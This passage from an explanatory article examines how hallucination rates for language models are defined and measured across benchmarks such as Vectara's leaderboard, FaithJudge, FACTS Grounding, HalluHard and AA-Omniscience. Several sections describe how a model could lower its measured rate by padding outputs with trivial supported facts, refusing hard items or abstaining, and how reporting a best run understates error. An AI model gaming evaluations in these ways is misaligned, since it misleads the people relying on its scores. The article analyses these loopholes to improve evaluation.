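The choice of weights can change which system has the lower hallucination rate. Suppose that in every 20 facts, system A states one that contradicts the reference text and system B states three that the text doesn't mention. Without weights, A has a rate of 5% and B has 15%. If a contradiction counts five times as much as an addition, A's rate rises to 25% and B's stays at 15%. The order reverses once the weight passes three, and nothing in the data determines whether two or five is right. Weighting also requires verifiers to distinguish contradictions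 from additions, which they often get wrong.

Severity weights are easier to defend when specialists set them in advance, as doctors can for clinical notes. Even then, publishing the unweighted rate and the number of major errors separately is clearer, because readers can then apply their own weights, which they can't do with a single weighted score.

### Repeated and trivial facts

A model can raise its support rate by repeating itself or stating the obvious. Suppose the bridge summary also said that the bridge has supports, that someone inspected it, and that the closure took place in March. The news item supports all three additions, so the support rate would rise from 2/5 (40%) to 5/8 (63%), although the reader would learn nothing new and the three unsupported claims would remain.

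Core, a method Jiang and colleagues published in 2024, filters the list of facts before scoring. It estimates how informative each fact is, giving little weight to what a reader could guess from the topic alone. It then selects the most informative set in which no fact entails another. In the padded bridge summary, "inspectors found cracks in a quarter of the bridge's supports" entails both that the bridge has supports and that someone inspected it, and the second statement about March repeats the first. Core should drop all three additions, which returns the score to 2/5. An evaluator can add Core to FActScore or a similar method as a step between decomposition and verification.

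Core depends on another model's judgements about entailment, which can be wrong. It can also drop a supported claim because a stronger, unsupported one entails it. If an output says both that repairs are expected to cost £4 million and that they will cost £4 million, Core may keep only the second. It also does nothing about outputs that are short and safe, because they have no padding to remove.

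*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tries to limit the advantage of writing few claims by checking five claims from each response where possible. This stops long responses from dominating the rate. But if a model makes only cautious claims, the sampled claims will be cautious too, so a completeness score is still necessary.

### Vectara's leaderboard

Since 2023, Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, has ranked models by how often they hallucinate in summaries. Each model summarises every article in a private collection, and Vectara's own classifier, HHEM, gives each summary a score between 0 and 1. Vectara counts any summary that scores below 0.5 as hallucinated. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries counted this way, so a summary with one invented detail counts the same as a summary with ten.

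The original collection had about 1,000 articles with a median length of 217 words, according to Tamber and colleagues. By 2025 the best models' rates were so low that the ranking barely separated them. That April, Vectara listed OpenAI's o3-mini, with reasoning set to high, at 0.8%.

In November 2025, Vectara replaced the collection with 7,731 articles of up to 32,000 tokens (roughly 24,000 words) on subjects such as law, medicine and finance. They range from easy news stories to text as dense as a computer chip manual. Rates rose sharply, and the lowest at launch was 3.3%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The newly released Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Lenz quotes a March 2026 copy of the board that lists Amazon's Nova Micro at 5.5%.

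The rates rose even though the models had not become worse. Vectara attributes the rise to harder and longer articles, and its results support this, since rates were higher for complex articles and generally higher for long ones. But Vectara also changed the prompt. Part of the rise may also come from the classifier, because the new leaderboard uses the commercial version of HHEM, while Tamber and colleagues describe the old one as using the open version.

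The effect of article length also comes partly from summary length. The new prompt limits a summary to 20% of the article's length, which allows about 40 words for a 217-word article and nearly 5,000 for the longest ones. Longer summaries contain more facts, so more of these summaries will include an error even if the error rate per fact stays the same. Measuring errors per fact would show how much of the trend remains after accounting for this.

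Vectara leaves refusals out of the hallucination rate and separately publishes the share of articles that each model summarised. The second figure matters because a model could lower its rate by refusing difficult articles. Suppose a model hallucinates on half of 100 hard articles and on 5% of 900 easy ones. Its rate is 95/1,000, or 9.5%. If it refused all the hard ones, its rate would fall to 5%. Vectara's launch chart of the top 25 included only models that answered at least 95% of the time. Under that limit, the same model could still refuse 50 hard articles, which would lower its rate to 7.4%.

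The prompt also includes an instruction not to infer anything, which is stricter than the rule adopted earlier. "Cracks in a quarter of its supports" follows from the news item, but a model that writes it has arguably broken the instruction. HHEM may or may not fail the sentence, because the classifier applies the standard it learned in training, not the prompt's instruction.

### FaithJudge

Tamber and colleagues also rank models with FaithJudge, the more accurate judge described earlier. FaithJudge is given other outputs based on the same source, along with annotators' labels, the passages they marked as hallucinated, and references to the source. With more of these examples, it caught more hallucinations but passed slightly fewer clean summaries.

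Better verdicts produced a better ranking of models. Tamber and colleagues ranked the ten models in FaithBench using the human labels, counting every kind of hallucination, and compared that ranking with the automatic ones. Of the 45 possible pairs of models, Vectara's older leaderboard put 16 in the wrong order and FaithJudge put 6.

The FaithJudge board covers summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of businesses, using sources from FaithBench and RAGTruth. These are 2025 figures for some of the models:

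| Model | Overall rate | FaithBench summaries | RAGTruth summaries | Answers | Business descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (experimental) | 7.6% | 18/72 | 14/150 | 1/139 | 6/150 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10.2% | 21/72 | 10/150 | 1/139 | 20/150 |
| o3-mini (high reasoning) | 12.5% | 25/72 | 12/150 | 9/139 | 18/150 |
| GPT-4o | 15.9% | 29/72 | 15/150 | 7/139 | 30/150 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.1% | 28/72 | 22/150 | 13/139 | 19/150 |
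| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.4% | 32/72 | 19/150 | 17/139 | 77/150 |

The overall rate pools all 511 responses. Averaging the four tasks equally would give Gemini 2.5 Pro 9.8% instead of 7.6%, because the difficult FaithBench articles would count for more. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet differ by one response, which is too small a difference to rank them. Later in the year, the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) put Gemini 2.5 Flash at 6.3% and the released Gemini 2.5 Pro at 6.7%.

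These rates are probably higher than the same models would get on ordinary documents. FaithBench contains only hard cases, and Tamber and colleagues dropped the RAGTruth sources on which no earlier model had hallucinated. They also count invalid responses, such as a failure to summarise at all, as hallucinations.

The rate still depends heavily on the judge. Tamber and colleagues had three models judge the same 511 responses from o3-mini, and gave all three the human examples. Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged 29 responses (5.7%), o3-mini itself flagged 64 (12.5%), and Llama 4 Maverick flagged 94 (18.4%). A reader who saw only one of these rates could not tell that another judge might double or halve it.

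### FACTS Grounding

A model can avoid hallucination by saying almost nothing, so FACTS Grounding tests each response twice. In the original procedure (Google DeepMind, 2024), judges first decide whether the response properly addresses the user's request. If it doesn't, it is ineligible and fails. They then decide whether the supplied document supports each eligible response. The judges were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, and the final score is an average over the three judges and all 1,719 prompts. Using judges from three companies limits the advantage that any model gets from a judge that favours its style.

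The score is the share of responses that are both useful and supported, so subtracting it from 100% does not give a hallucination rate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses are ineligible and 150 of the remaining 900 contain something unsupported. The score is 750/1,000, or 75%. Subtracting that from 100% gives 25%, but the hallucination rate among eligible responses is 150/900, or about 17%.

In December 2025, *The FACTS Leaderboard* gave these scores for the second version of the test:

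| Model | Grounding score | Overall FACTS score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 ± 2.0 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 ± 2.1 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 ± 2.1 | 68.8 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 ± 2.3 | 53.6 |

The relevant score in Google DeepMind (2025) is Grounding, but it is easy to use the overall score by mistake. The overall score averages four benchmarks, and only Grounding tests long responses against a supplied document. The others test what a model remembers, how well it searches, and how accurately it answers questions about images. Gemini 3 Pro had the best overall score but was five points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro on Grounding.

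The margins are about as large as chance variation between 1,719 prompts would produce, so they appear to exclude judge error. A three-point difference between two models could still come from a judge that penalizes one model's phrasing.

### Rates that measure something else

*HalluHard* has no fixed reference text. A model answers questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines or programming, and must cite a source for each factual claim. Another model then asks two follow-up questions. For the first three subjects, the reference text is in effect whatever the model cites. The judge finds each cited source online, reads the full text where it can, and fails a claim if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. A true claim with the wrong citation therefore fails. The extractor takes only claims that come with a citation, so a model that cites less has fewer claims checked.

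Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the judge checks them for invented packages and functions and fails the whole response if it finds one. The published average therefore combines per-claim rates for three subjects with a per-response rate for programming. Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate was 60.0% without web search and 30.2% with it.

The breakdowns are more informative than the average. On research questions, GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search cited a source that failed the check in 6.4% of claims, but the source did not support what the model said in 51.6%. Search mostly stopped the model from inventing papers, but the model still often misreported what real papers said. Fan and colleagues also found that rates rose over the conversation on the subjects with citations, partly because models repeated earlier mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references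 in a first answer appeared again later. People and the judge agreed on 87.9% of verdicts about content, but that comparison covered only ten responses, all on research questions.

AA-Omniscience has no reference text at all. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, asked models 6,000 short factual questions without documents or search tools, and told them not to answer unless they were confident. Their formula is

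hallucination rate = incorrect answers ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + unanswered)

The denominator excludes correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. It therefore describes the model's tendency to guess. At launch, GPT-5 with high reasoning answered 39% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it answered about 49% of all questions incorrectly (0.81 × 61%).

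Jackson and colleagues also calculate an index by subtracting the percentage of incorrect answers from the percentage of correct ones. Abstaining doesn't lower the score, so a model that refused every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models in the original test.

### One model, several rates

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both released in 2025, have results on most of these measures. The table shows the FACTS scores as failure rates for comparison.

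| Measure | What the percentage counts | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara | Summaries that HHEM scores below 0.5 | Over 10% | 13.6% |
| FACTS Grounding | Responses that are unsupported or don't address the request | 30.4% | 31.0% |
| HalluHard, no web search | Cited claims, or whole programming responses, that fail | 64.8% | 61.9% |
| AA-Omniscience | Wrong answers among questions not answered correctly | 81% | |

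Most of the range, from about 10% to 81%, comes from differences in the tests' tasks and in what they count. The settings also differ slightly, but that can hardly explain so wide a range. For someone choosing a model to summarise contracts, the first two rows are relevant and the last can be ignored.

Newer models show the same problem within a single test. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the harder version from October 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting has the best index, 67, and answered 79% of questions correctly. The 12-point gap between those figures means that it answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly. Since it did not answer 21% of the questions correctly, the formula gives the same answers a hallucination rate of about 57% (12/21).

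A version of Gemini 4 has the lowest rate on that page, 4%, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has 8%. A small model can get a rate this low by declining to answer nearly everything it doesn't know. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a low rate of 26% in the original test, although it answered only 16% of the questions correctly and about 22% incorrectly. Its published rate is less than half of Fable 5.2's, but it answered nearly twice as large a share of all questions incorrectly, even though its questions were easier.

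### Are reasoning models less faithful in summaries?

Vectara's leaderboard has led many people to think that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, are worse at summarising than other models. The reasoning models that Vectara singled out at the 2025 launch had rates above 10%, while the model with the lowest rate, 3.3%, was small and fast. Vectara had already reported that DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, hallucinated more than its ordinary model, V3.

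Other results don't fit. The 0.8% rate on Vectara's old leaderboard came from a reasoning model. Across FaithJudge's two summary tasks combined, Gemini 2.5 Pro hallucinated in 14% of its summaries and o3-mini in 17%, compared with 20% for GPT-4o, which does not reason first. The judge was o3-mini, so its own result deserves less trust. On FACTS Grounding, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest of the scores above, but OpenAI's o3, also a reasoning model, scored only 36.2.

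Summary length is one possible explanation for Vectara's results, because reasoning models may write longer summaries. Under the formula for independent facts, a model with a rate of 13.6% would need roughly 4.4 times as many facts in its summaries to have the same error rate per fact as a model with 3.3%. Length could account for part of the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and the leader, but probably not all of it unless their summaries differ enormously in length. Vectara publishes average summary lengths, so readers can check this for any pair of models.

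The classifier could also be at fault. Reasoning models may combine facts from different parts of an article, and automatic judges often reject valid deductions. HHEM might therefore wrongly flag more of the reasoning models' summaries even if they were as faithful as those of other models. The open version of HHEM had a balanced accuracy of between 53% and 77% on whole summaries in four test sets, which is low enough to allow such a bias. Vectara's announcement gives no error rates for the commercial version. Labelling a few hundred flagged summaries from each kind of model by hand would show whether the bias exists.

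A third possibility is that the models really add more, because they draw on knowledge from training or infer what the article leaves out. Fan and colleagues argue that such tests partly measure whether a model follows an instruction to use only the supplied text. These additions would still count as hallucination under the rule adopted earlier, but a clearer prompt might reduce them.

The best evidence on how reasoning affects hallucination comes from switching it on and off in the same model, because comparisons between different models can't separate its effect from those of size, training data or style. Fan and colleagues did this for legal questions, where GPT-5.2 failed on 46.4% of claims without reasoning, 28.8% with a little, 33.5% with a medium amount and 25.7% with the most. DeepSeek's reasoning and ordinary modes were almost level across all four subjects, at 76.8% and 75.8%. But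 these questions came without a document, and a model that reasons its way to a better citation might still embellish a summary.

Vectara's figures are good evidence that several leading reasoning models do badly on its test, but weak evidence that reasoning is the cause. A proper test would run one model with reasoning on and off over the same articles, hold summary length fixed, and have people check a sample of the facts.

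### What a report must state

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, describes how little a bare percentage can tell readers. On the day OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its page first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2%, and by the next day the figure was 4.2% again. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points between runs. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, pointed out that the model's technical documentation did not give the number of test items. With 100 items, the margin of error around 4.2% would be about four points, so the change to 2% could be due to chance. With 10,000 items, the margin would be 0.4 points, and the change would need another explanation.

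The table lists what readers need in order to interpret a rate, with entries from an invented evaluation of news summaries.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Reference text | The full news article, and nothing else |
| Rule for "supported" | Entailment with common knowledge; true additions count as unsupported; full wording attached |
| Unit and averaging | 7.7% of facts unsupported, pooled over all summaries; 27% of summaries contain at least one |
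| Verifier and its error rates | Name, version, prompt and threshold; sensitivity 0.70 and specificity 0.95 on 300 facts that people labelled; rates corrected for these errors, with 95% intervals |
| Length | 988 summaries of 988 articles; 6 facts and 70 words on average; method of splitting and of removing duplicates |
| Refusals | 12 of 1,000 requests, left out of both rates |
| Completeness | 71% of key facts conveyed, from lists that two editors wrote |

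The report should also include the exact model and settings that produced the outputs, and whether the figure comes from one run or the best of several. Choosing the best run gives a lower rate than users will experience. OpenAI noted that the scores on its page were the maximum at any level of reasoning effort.

Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that companies should explain what changed in the assessment whenever they revise a score. The clearest way to do this for a hallucination rate is to score the same saved outputs with the old and new methods and publish both results.
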